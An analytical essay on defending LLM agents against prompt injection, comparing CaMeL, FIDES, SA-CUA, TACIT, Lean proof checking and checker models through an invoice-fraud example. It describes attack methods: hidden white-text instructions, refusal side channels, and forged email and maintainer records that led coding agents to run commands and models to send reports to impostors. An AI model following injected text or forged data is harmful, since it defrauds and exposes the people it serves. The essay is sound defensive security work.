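Any useful system with labels needs exceptions, and its guarantee is only as good as those exceptions. Costa and colleagues propose a limited exception based on how much information an untrusted value can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is hardly enough for an injected instruction. Their system, FIDES, can record in the label that a value is a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list, and a policy can then accept that value where it would refuse free text. They did not turn this feature on in their tests. Garby and colleagues object that on a given run nobody can tell an intended exception of this kind from a real leak. They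 prefer to make exceptions with a command that a reviewer can find in the code.

At the invoice company, someone who writes an invoice and can choose any fourteen digits has about 46.5 bits of influence over where the money goes. If they can only choose among 400 approved accounts, they have log₂ 400, or about 8.6 bits. The amount is harder to restrict. Even with a limit of 5,000 euros per payment, there are 500,000 possible amounts in whole cents, which is almost 19 bits.

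Counting the bits in a model's output measures how many outputs an attacker can choose between, but not how much harm he can do. If the model could only answer yes or no to whether to pay an invoice in full, that single bit could cost the company 5,000 euros. To endorse an amount safely, the system still needs a purchase order to compare it with.

### What a refusal can reveal

Even a correct refusal can leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an injected instruction that directs an agent to read the file where a Linux computer stores its encrypted passwords. The security software blocks the request, and the agent receives none of the contents. But if the error is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", it reveals that the file exists, and the agent can email that to the attacker. Because the email contains no data from the file, a tracker that follows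 only data does not label it.

A single fact of this kind may be of little use, but an attacker can ask for many. An invoice could instruct the model to request the contracts of fifty named companies and note which requests the system refused and which companies it had no record of. The results would show which of the fifty supply the company that received the invoice.

In the formal description of FIDES, a forbidden tool call ends the run. In the version that Costa and colleagues tested, the agent gets a message that the call broke a policy and continues its task. This lets the agent complete more tasks, but it also lets it act on what it has learned.

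Chinaei's remedy is a monitor that records refusals as well as data. It links each refusal to the next tool call, on the assumption that the refusal may have influenced the call, and blocks any call that such a link leads to. It stopped all three attacks he tried, while a simpler monitor stopped none. He designed each attack so that stopping it required a feature only his monitor had, so the result shows that the features work but gives little evidence of how often they would matter.

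He accepts that the monitor, which relies only on timing, will sometimes block harmless calls. Taken literally, though, his algorithm also counts the blocked second call as a new refusal, links it to the third call and blocks that too, so one mistyped file name could stop an agent for the rest of the session. A simpler precaution is to return the same error for forbidden and missing files. The agent then can't tell an attacker whether a file is forbidden or missing, but it also can't tell an honest user why the request failed.

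## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Once an agent has opened an untrusted document, the system labels everything the agent writes afterwards as untrusted, and soon the agent can do very little. A designer can avoid some of this by using two language models: a planner, which chooses the actions and never sees untrusted text, and a reader, which sees that text but has no tools. If an invoice contains instructions hidden in white text, only the reader sees them, and it can't act on them.

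### Willison's dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed this separation. The design also has a controller, a conventional program that runs the tools and carries values between the two models. Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The planner requests the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The planner then requests a summary of $VAR1, so the controller passes the email to the reader and stores the result as $VAR2. Finally, the planner instructs the controller to display $VAR2. Throughout, the planner receives only the variable names, not the text of the email or the summary.

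The summary has to stay hidden from the planner because a reader compromised by an injection may repeat the injection in its output. Willison allows one exception, when the reader's task is to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the planner.

He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. Even without such a mistake, a hostile email could produce a summary that persuades the user to paste private data, disguised as random characters, into an attacker's website.

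In 2025 he added a note that a paper from Google DeepMind had found a further flaw. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a team's messages and email him that the meeting is at three. The planner requests the right steps in the right order, but anyone who can post to the team can post a false address for Bob. The agent then follows those steps and sends the message to a stranger.

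### CaMeL

The DeepMind researchers, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, built a system called CaMeL that keeps the two models and adds labels to the values that pass between them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planner receives the user's request and writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. At this stage it has seen no untrusted data.
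2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from a document, the interpreter gives the document to the reader, which returns a value of the kind the program asked for, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter records the sources of every value and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their records, and allows or refuses the call.

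A policy is a short Python function. The one for changing a password allows the call only if the new password came from the user. The records can distinguish between parts of the same item. In a calendar event, for example, the description is trusted only if the user wrote it. If a call violates a policy, the interpreter can prompt the user to confirm it, according to TechSpot.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the design after what he considered two and a half years of very little progress.

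The planner is slightly less isolated than the first step suggests. If the program fails, CaMeL sends the planner an error message, which untrusted data may have influenced, and has it write another program. CaMeL censors these messages, but Garby and colleagues point out that the censorship has no formal guarantee. Retrying can also repeat actions. If a program fails after paying 119 invoices, a carelessly written second program could pay them all again.

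### What a dishonest supplier can still change

Suppose a clerk at the invoice company asks CaMeL to pay the day's invoices. The planner might write this program, to which comments have been added for what an outsider can influence:

```
invoices = get_invoices("today")        # can add more invoices
for invoice in invoices:                # so can make the loop run longer
    record = ask_reader(
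        "Find the supplier, amount and account number",
        invoice)                        # can change all three values
    pay(record.account, record.amount)  # can't turn this into another action
```

If the white text on an invoice contains an instruction to email the supplier list to a competitor, the system does not send the email, because the program has no step that sends email and the reader cannot add one. The planner wrote the program before anybody opened an invoice, so the system calls only the tools that the program names, whatever the invoices contain and however the reader behaves.

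Separating the two models does not by itself protect the values that go into tool calls, so a plain forged invoice still gets the thief paid. The model that reads therefore remains in the trusted computing base (TCB) for the rules about accounts and amounts.

CaMeL's policies are meant to fix this. A policy that lets `pay` accept account numbers only from trusted sources would also block payment of the genuine invoices, as would any check based only on the source label. But a policy could also check the number itself against the approved list, as the payment service does, although the amount would still come from the invoice.

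CaMeL doesn't add much for this company, because the planner would write much the same program every morning, and a programmer could write it once and check it properly. The planner is more useful when users make requests that nobody foresaw. The system's operator must then trust it to write a program that does what the user wanted, because a policy that blocks forbidden payments would still allow a permitted payment that nobody requested.

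### What AgentDojo measures

Most of the evidence about CaMeL comes from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks also used to test Kairos, FIDES and Randori. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced it with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases, and later versions have more than 900. The tasks involve office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. The attacker's text appears where a stranger could realistically have put it, such as in the body of an email, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Conventional code then checks the simulation to see, for instance, whether money has moved.

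AgentDojo gives two figures for a defence, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes and the share of attacks that succeed. It does not test the defence against a determined attacker, because AgentDojo describes its included attacks as relatively simple, and a fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to a new defence.

Garby and colleagues report that two injections counted as successful in CaMeL's own evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document, which CaMeL's designers consider outside the threats it addresses. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring code wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

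*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL that stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The rival defence completed 59 of the tasks but let a few attacks through.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies switched off and then on, which separates the effect of having two models from the effect of the policies:

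| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no policies | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, with policies | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, no policies | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, with policies | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Each configuration should have had 432 attacked runs, but many of these runs did not finish. Separating the models stopped all but five of 622 attacks. The policies stopped the other five but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. Given these figures, a company might reasonably leave the policies off.

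That would be a mistake if real attackers behaved differently from AgentDojo's. As in the Randori tests, fixing the plan in advance is enough to stop about two thirds of the banking attacks. An attacker who understood the design would target the values instead of the plan.

### Attacks that forge data

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested attacks of this kind in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. Their injected text imitates facts that the model has good reason to trust, such as the name of an email's sender, rather than giving the model an instruction.

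An email tool returns each message as a record, with punctuation marking where the sender's name ends and the body begins. An attacker can write a body that contains what looks like the end of that record and the start of another, from a different sender. Conventional software still parses this as one email, because it marks the attacker's quotation marks as ordinary characters, but a language model often treats it as two. Even when Choi and colleagues used dollar signs in place of quotation marks, GPT-5.2 accepted the forgery 38.8% of the time.

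At the invoice company, a supplier's email could contain a fake second email in which the finance director approves a new bank account. If the program uses the reader to find the account the director approved, the reader may return the thief's number just by doing that task, without following any instructions in the email.

Choi and colleagues added 108 of these attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against agents based on GPT-5.2. Without a defence, 49.1% succeeded. AgentDojo's 935 ordinary injections succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the same undefended agent, so on the standard attacks there was almost nothing left for a second model to prevent. (Older models did far worse in the Kairos tests, and attackers who adapt may still do better than 0.2%.)

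With CaMeL's two models and no policies, 25.0% of the 108 forgeries succeeded, because the reader extracted false values and the program used them. Turning on the normal policies reduced this only to 23.1%, or two fewer successful attacks.

The improvement was small because of a bug. When the reader extracted a value from a tool's response, CaMeL's code failed to pass on the label marking the response as untrusted, so the policies treated the forged value as trusted. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. The 23.1% therefore measures one version of the software and is a poor guide to what the design could do.

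No forgery succeeded under strict policies, which also track untrusted data that affects which steps a program takes. But the agent completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks under these policies, while the undefended agent completed 86.5%.

Two less demanding defences kept most of the agent's usefulness. Adding random characters to field names, so that an attacker cannot imitate them, cut the attack success rate to 28.7%, while the agent completed 83.3% of its tasks. Progent, which restricts tool calls with written permissions, cut the rate to 22.2%, while the agent completed 81.4%. Either might be the better choice for low-value work, but neither guarantees protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

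The same method worked on real products. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all accepted a forged GitHub comment that seemed to come from a project's maintainer, and ran the command it recommended. All three asked the user for approval first, but this was little help because their explanations repeated the forgery.

Besides the leak through an untaken branch, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once it was inserted into a longer piece of text. If a program built the payment reference "Invoice 1047 from Acme" out of a supplier's own words, the interpreter would no longer have marked those words as untrusted. CaMeL moves trust from the reading model to the interpreter. This is an improvement because people can read and repair the interpreter's code, but until they do, the reading model may still be in the TCB.

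### Why so many tasks fail

Four groups have now published figures for how much ordinary work CaMeL completes with its policies on:

| Source | Model | Tasks | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | Not the same set-up as the others | All 97 | 29.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, strict policies | GPT-5.2 | 96 | 36.5% |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5 | 16 in banking | 37.5% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | All 97 | 50.5% |

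Nikolaou and colleagues also report a completion rate of 37.5% on the banking tasks alone, or six of sixteen. Three models from different companies completed the same share, which suggests that the policies limit how many of these tasks can be completed and that a more capable planner would not complete many more.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own extension of it on the same 97 tasks. In 22 of them the planner was at fault, because both systems allowed its plan but the plan did not do what the user wanted. A stronger model should help with those. Both systems blocked the plan in another 17.

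Some of the blocked tasks ought to fail. In AgentDojo, an agent succeeds if it pays a bill exactly as a text file directs, and fails if it refuses because anyone could have written the file. A company might prefer the refusal. Garby and colleagues quote the designers of another defence, TypeGuard, who found that many of the tasks involve flows of information "that no secure policy would admit". For a company that wants such refusals, the drop in completed tasks therefore overstates how much useful work the policies block, though the company still has to pay the bill some other way.

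### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks whether its policy allows a tool call when the program reaches that call. A program might read 200 invoices and run the reader on each one before CaMeL blocks the payment. Because the planner writes the whole program in advance, software can check for some of these problems before the program runs.

Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, does this. It turns the program into a diagram of every route that execution could take and marks which values come from untrusted sources. A model checker, a tool that searches such diagrams exhaustively, then tests them against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens always or eventually. For the invoice program, one rule could be

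**AG**(call_pay ⇒ account_trusted)

where **AG** means "at every point on every route". If the rule fails, the checker produces a route that breaks it, and the planner gets a description of that route and a chance to repair the program.

CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 AgentDojo policies examined. Others depend on facts that only emerge when the program runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file, so CaMeL still has to check those at run time. CaMeLoT treats a value as untrusted whenever its source is uncertain, so it may reject safe programs.

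Checking the whole program can also enforce rules about what must eventually happen, which a monitor cannot do. For example, the check can confirm that every path from reading an invoice leads to a payment or to a clerk. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty plans for a simulated security office, including one that opened an incident ticket and never closed it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this result because they had chosen rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express. The check covers only what the program will attempt, so an invoice would still go unpaid if the bank rejected the payment.

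### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

All these methods work best if the planner can write the program without information from the documents, but often it can't. For example, a person who asks an agent to fix a fault discussed on a web page wants the agent to read the page and then decide what to do.

One of AgentDojo's banking tasks shows how separation can fail in such a case. The user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner cannot see the file, so in Garby and colleagues' tests without policies it wrote a program that used the reader to identify what the instructions called for and included a branch for each tool. The planner and reader remained separate, but the reader controlled every action, so an attacker who changed the file could use any tool. This happened in two of the five successful attacks.

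The guarantee that the system calls only the tools named in the program therefore rules out more when the program is more specific. For a request like "pay today's invoices", it rules out nearly everything a thief might want besides a payment, but for "do what the file says" it rules out nothing.

A planner can sometimes prepare for a few possibilities, for example by writing a program that pays an invoice below 5,000 euros and sends a larger one to a clerk. The untrusted amount then determines which branch runs, but both branches are acceptable. The planner could also receive a yes-or-no answer and plan again, but if one of the two resulting plans is harmful, a single false answer is enough to trigger it.

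Otherwise the designer has to let untrusted text influence the plan, ask a person, or give up the task. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports on a paper by eleven researchers who openly choose the last option. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems with several agents, but dividing the work among more agents doesn't avoid the choice.

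### Hiding the untrusted parts of a screen

Agents that operate a computer through its screen depend on what they read at almost every step. A screenshot of an email program shows its buttons and the text of a stranger's email together, with no labels to separate them. Hiding the screenshot from the planner keeps it from reading any injection in the email, but also makes the buttons harder to find.

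SA-CUA, the system Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) present in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, lets the planner see part of the screen. It starts with the whole screen masked and uncovers only what the operator of the site or program controls, such as menus and toolbars. Anything it fails to recognise stays masked, which leaves the planner with less information but doesn't help an attacker.

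SA-CUA decides what to uncover using the accessibility tree, a description of the screen's elements that operating systems provide for screen readers. A language model proposes rules for each type of page. It sees the tree with its text removed, so that an attacker's words cannot influence it. A further check can delete rules but not add any. While the agent works, conventional software applies the rules, and the agent may click and type only in uncovered areas.

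The researchers tested the masking on 160 screens they had labelled by hand, which contained about 6,500 untrusted elements with room for free text. SA-CUA left none of these elements visible. On web pages, an earlier method that starts with everything visible and hides what seems untrusted missed 44.1% of such elements with one model and 36.7% with another. SA-CUA's result does not prove that it never leaks. If the 160 screens were a random sample, the true share of screens with a leak could be as high as 1.9%, at 95% confidence.

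SA-CUA achieves this by hiding a great deal, including 77% of the trusted elements when Qwen3.8-27B proposed the rules and 62% when GPT-5.6-Luna did. It also uncovers some untrusted elements, such as prices and dates, on the grounds that they are too short and regular to contain an instruction.

The planner can ask a reader model about the masked areas, but it receives the answer as a hidden variable. It can't read the value or act on it until the value has been endorsed. To endorse it, a component that has never seen the value works out from trusted sources what it should be, and conventional software compares the two. For example, if a user wants a Python package that prints coloured text and a forum post recommends "termcolor", the planner first names the package it would expect from its own knowledge. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't make it accept a name of their choice.

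Asking another model whether the value looks right would be unsafe, because a malicious value could include text that causes that model to approve it. The rule also helps the invoice company. If a clerk asks the agent to pay Acme's invoice, software can find Acme's account in the approved list without opening the invoice, then compare its number with the one on the invoice. But if the clerk asks it to pay whatever has arrived, the invoice determines whose account to expect, and a dishonest supplier can pick any of the 400.

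Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an undefended agent and with CaMeL-CUA, a version of CaMeL for computer screens. These are the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner:

| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Completed, no defence | Completed, CaMeL-CUA | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection apart from the task (42) | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| Injection mixed into the task (65) | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
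| Injection replaces a value (78) | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Desktop work, no attack (36) | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Web tasks, no attack (99) | – | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

No attack succeeded against either defence. SA-CUA completed far more work than CaMeL-CUA, and under attack it nearly kept up with the undefended agent.

The last two rows are probably a better guide to everyday use, because Seip and colleagues developed their methods of endorsement with the attacked tasks in mind. On the other tasks, SA-CUA completed only a little over half as many as the undefended agent. Many of those tasks require the agent to act on information it cannot independently verify. With GPT-5.6-Luna, SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, or 4.2 times with caching, which reuses earlier computation.

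The one small test described here is too small to settle whether a stronger model would make this separation unnecessary. Seip and colleagues gave ten of their hardest attacks to Claude Opus 5 with its standard safeguards, and it resisted all of them while completing all ten tasks. Two of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a sales report to an impostor whose address resembled a colleague's. But even if a quarter of such attacks succeeded against a model, it would have about a 6% chance of resisting ten in a row, and nobody had adapted these attacks to Opus.

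SA-CUA's guarantee holds only if the user lists trusted sites and contacts and no attacker has taken over any of them. Seip and colleagues accept GitHub as an authority when endorsing values, even though strangers can publish there, because some tasks would otherwise be impossible. The guarantee covers only integrity, so the agent could still put confidential information in a public post.

Before starting, SA-CUA sends back requests that are too vague to check, such as "follow the instructions on screen". A precise request can also fail if it depends on a fact that no trusted source can confirm. For example, if a user wants a laptop that meets some condition, and the only evidence that it does is the seller's description, the agent cannot safely buy the laptop on its own.

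## Checking the model's output before relying on it

People can sometimes confirm a stranger's claim without trusting the stranger. If someone claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check, and it doesn't matter who found them or why. A seller's description of a laptop is much harder to confirm, and most of what a language model writes is somewhere between the two in difficulty.

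A check is complete for a policy if no output that breaks the policy can pass it. If everything the model writes has to pass such a check, the model is outside the trusted computing base (TCB) for that policy and the check is inside it. The system can then justifiably raise the integrity label of any output that passes. The payment service's check against its 400 accounts is complete for the rule about accounts but not for the rule about amounts.

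### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language in which people can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program, the kernel, can check every step. The check does not depend on where the proof came from. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) treats even Lean's own proof-writing tools as untrusted, because those tools and Lean's mathematical library run to millions of lines of code that may contain bugs. A bug there could produce a wrong proof, but the kernel would reject it. In the work that *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes, people don't read the proofs and check only whether the kernel accepted the proof and whether the statement is the intended one.

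A dishonest model could leave the mathematics alone and attack the software around the kernel. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, prepared for this when they tested five models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model worked in a container with no network access, and only the source text of its proof ever left. Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, then compiled the proof in a sandbox and accepted it only under three conditions:

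- The theorem had to be identical to a trusted copy, along with every definition it depended on, so a model could not make a problem trivial by redefining a word such as "prime".
- The proof could use only Lean's three standard axioms, so a model could not simply assume the result.
- The kernel had to accept the whole proof when Comparator replayed it from scratch, whatever the model's own copy of Lean had reported.

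This leaves the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox in the TCB.

Less strict checks have let bad proofs through. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a bug in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let one command report success when no theorem had passed the kernel's ordinary check. The bug affected at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean. *AXLE* (2026) presents a faster checker that skips the replay, and so does not protect against a submission that installs unchecked results directly. Its designers think this is rarely a problem with AI-written proofs. The added speed is worth that risk if the model only makes mistakes, but relying on this checker with a hostile model would put the model back in the TCB.

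### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some of the main results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, as thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly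 serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The same model, in the same release, produced some theorems that a mathematician can rely on and others that a referee still needs to check. The only difference was how the theorems had been checked, since the model was equally untrusted in both cases.

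Formal proofs take extra work, which helps explain why OpenAI released so many results without them. A month earlier it had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. OpenAI said that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and that formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A formal proof may also depend on standard results that Lean's library lacks, and the model then has to prove those too. A complete check can reject a correct argument because the model could not put it into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that their test may therefore understate how good the models are at mathematics. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the other four models solved none.

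### What the kernel does not check

The kernel can confirm that a proof proves a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its writer intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched about 10,000 problems in widely used Lean collections, some of which overlap, and found 398 defects that a computer could certify. These included theorems with counterexamples and theorems whose assumptions contradicted each other, so anything could be proved from them.

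Lean's arithmetic can cause mistakes of this kind. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose the invoice company wanted a proof that its software never accepts a credit note larger than the invoice, and wrote the rule as total − credit ≥ 0. That holds for any two natural numbers, so the kernel would accept a valid proof of the rule even if the software accepted credit notes larger than the invoice.

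Someone therefore has to read the statement, though it is usually much shorter than the proof. Bloom reviewed all 18 statements that software had written for his and Adamczewski's test. If he had misread one and missed an error, Comparator would have checked the proof against the wrong statement.

A Lean proof also does not show that the written proof beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative between −1 and 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. This verified the theorem, but the written argument still had the wrong factors.

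They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. The paper claims one estimate that needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI suggested its models may have produced two different proofs. If both are right, a mathematician can cite the main theorem with confidence, but anyone who borrows the estimate from the paper is still relying on the model.

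### TACIT, a compiler check on a hostile model's code

Few office tasks produce a theorem, but many can be done by writing a short program, which a compiler can check for narrower properties than full correctness. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, which protects secrets from an agent whose model may be cooperating fully with an attacker. The model has to write its actions as a Scala program, and the compiler accepts or rejects the program before any of it runs.

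TACIT uses capabilities, the tokens that Hardy proposed as a cure for the confused deputy. Each capability is a value that a program needs for a particular kind of action, such as writing to a file or using the network. The compiler works out which capabilities each function could use and records them in the function's type. A function with none is pure, so it can calculate but cannot write, send or print anything.

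When the program reads a secret file, it gets the contents inside a wrapper called `Classified`. It can hand the wrapper a function to apply to the secret, but the result comes back wrapped and the function must be pure:

```
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)             // accepted
secret.map(text => { file.write(text); text })   // rejected
```

The second line would copy the secret into an ordinary file. The compiler finds that the function uses `file` and rejects the program, whether the model was deceived, mistaken or malicious. TACIT also forbids the agent's code from using Scala's ways around the type system, such as unchecked conversions between types. If the program prints a secret, the user sees it on their terminal, but the model gets only `Classified(****)`. To summarise a secret document, the program can send it to a separate local model, and the summary also comes back wrapped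 in `Classified`.

Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of passwords and confidential documents. They paired each of twelve tasks with ten prompt injections, and added eleven requests in which the user asked for the secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them.

| Model | Trials without a leak, wrapped | Trials without a leak, unwrapped | Utility, wrapped | Utility, unwrapped |
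|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 131 of 131 | 129 of 131 | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 131 of 131 | 120 of 131 | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Utility is how often the agent's answer passed the checks for its task. Claude's lower utility without the wrapper may be due to the set-up, because Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

Claude leaked so little without the wrapper that its perfect score with the wrapper is weak evidence that the wrapper works. The compiler's rule is better evidence because it also covers programs that no model in the test wrote. The restriction had little effect on performance in ordinary work. On simulated customer service, three models did slightly better writing Scala than calling tools in the usual way, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. On a set of real programming problems, MiniMax did slightly worse, solving 41.7% instead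 of 43.3%.

The guarantee depends on the Scala compiler, TACIT's library, the software that runs the program, and the local model, which has access to the secrets. Scala's compiler is far larger than Lean's kernel, and its tracking of capabilities is still experimental. TACIT does not cover leaks through timing. If the agent is allowed to run outside commands, the compiler cannot check them, so the only restriction is the list of permitted commands. The types also do not ensure that the output is correct. TACIT could keep the invoice company's supplier list secret, but the compiler would accept either 1,000 or 10,000 because both are numbers.

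### Checks that narrow the choice

A check that cannot identify the right answer may still rule out most of the wrong ones. The list of 400 approved suppliers leaves the model about 8.6 bits of influence over who gets the money, so it can still choose the wrong supplier, but only one on the list. If it can also choose any amount up to 5,000 euros, to the cent, it has 400 × 500,000 = 200 million possible payments, or about 27.6 bits.

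The company can reduce that by using records the model did not write. Suppose it has 600 open purchase orders, each with a supplier and a price, and the payment service will pay only the exact price of an open order. The model can then choose among 600 payments, or about 9.2 bits. The model could still pay for goods that never arrived. If the service also requires the warehouse to have confirmed delivery, and it has done so for 150 of those orders, the model can choose among 150 payments, or about 7.2 bits, all of which the company owes.

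The check now catches every violation of the rules about accounts and amounts, as long as the service closes each order after paying it. Otherwise, a hostile model could get one order paid 200 times. The model may still match an invoice to the wrong order, but then the service pays a real debt early. The drawback is that bills without a purchase order, such as the electricity bill, have to go to a clerk.

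### Tests, formats and human approval

Many checks find some errors but miss others. A format check can confirm that a record contains a name, an amount and an account number of the right length. The two check digits in an international account number reveal most typing mistakes, but they don't reveal that someone has substituted a thief's account number, because that number has valid check digits too.

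Tests of results have a similar weakness. Adamczewski and Bloom describe HorizonMath, a collection of unsolved problems that accepts some formulas if their value matches a reference number to high precision. Its designers regard an accepted formula as a conjecture until someone proves it. A model could also pass by writing the number itself into its answer, so HorizonMath uses a second language model to check for this. Another collection uses a custom checking program for each problem. Its organisers removed two problems in July 2026 because the programs might not recognise correct solutions.

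People catch errors that no format check would, but they also miss some. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished research problems in the First Proof challenge. The group had found that two leading models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two of the proofs survived expert review. OpenAI then submitted its own attempts and, after feedback from experts, considered at least six likely to be correct. Even specialists concentrating on a few proofs disagreed, as other mathematicians soon identified possible gaps in at least one of the six, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

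A clerk who approves payments all day can struggle to stay alert for rare errors. If the model gets one amount in a thousand wrong and the clerk handles 200 invoices a day, careful reading would turn up about one mistake every five days. Approving every invoice unread would still be the right decision 99.9% of the time. Odersky and colleagues argue that people tire of confirmation requests and tend to ignore them, though they did not measure this themselves.

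Even a careful person can judge only what the screen shows. In Choi and colleagues' attacks, the agents repeated the attacker's forgery in their requests for approval. The company would do better to show its clerk the original invoice beside the purchase order, without the model's account of either, and to ask the clerk only about cases where the two disagree.

### A second model as the checker

A language model can also do the checking. It can read a whole invoice in seconds and notice something odd that no rule anticipated. But it reads the attacker's text too, and it will sometimes be wrong. If it catches 99% of attempts, a thief who keeps trying has the same odds as one whose white text works one time in a hundred. The table gives those odds for different numbers of independent attempts.

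| Attempts | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 459 | 99% |

To keep the risk to 1% over a hundred attempts, the checker would need to catch about 99.99% of them. This assumes the attempts are independent, which real ones may not be. If the checker rejects all of them for the same reason, such as the thief's account number, a hundred attempts give the thief no better chance than one. But a thief who finds wording that gets past the checker can use it again, and the checker is then likely to catch far fewer than 99% of the attempts.

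The company can lower the thief's odds without improving the checker by blocking a sender as soon as the checker catches one attempt. The thief then succeeds only if his first attempt gets through, so his chance falls from 63% to 1%. This works only if he can't come back under another name, which is easier to ensure with 400 known suppliers than with a mailbox open to anyone.

It also requires the company to act on alarms, many of which will be false. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of good records, it raises about two false alarms a day. The model makes an accidental mistake once every five days, so the clerk would see about ten false alarms for each one. Automatically blocking a supplier after every alarm would soon cut off many honest suppliers.

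### Several models voting

Redundancy seems to contradict the weakest-link rule, because a group of unreliable parts can be more reliable than any of them. John von Neumann (1956) showed how in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. Suppose three models each misread 5% of invoices, their errors are independent, and a simple program takes the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only when at least two models are, which happens with probability

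3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

By voting, the three models, each right 95% of the time, form a system that is right more than 99% of the time. Von Neumann also allowed for faults in the device that counts the votes. A single final vote cannot be more reliable than that device, so the company should count the votes with conventional software.

The improvement depends heavily on the models' errors being independent. Suppose that 3% of invoices are so badly scanned that all three models make the same mistake, and that their other errors are independent. Each model is still wrong 5% of the time, but the majority is now wrong 3.1% of the time instead of 0.7%.

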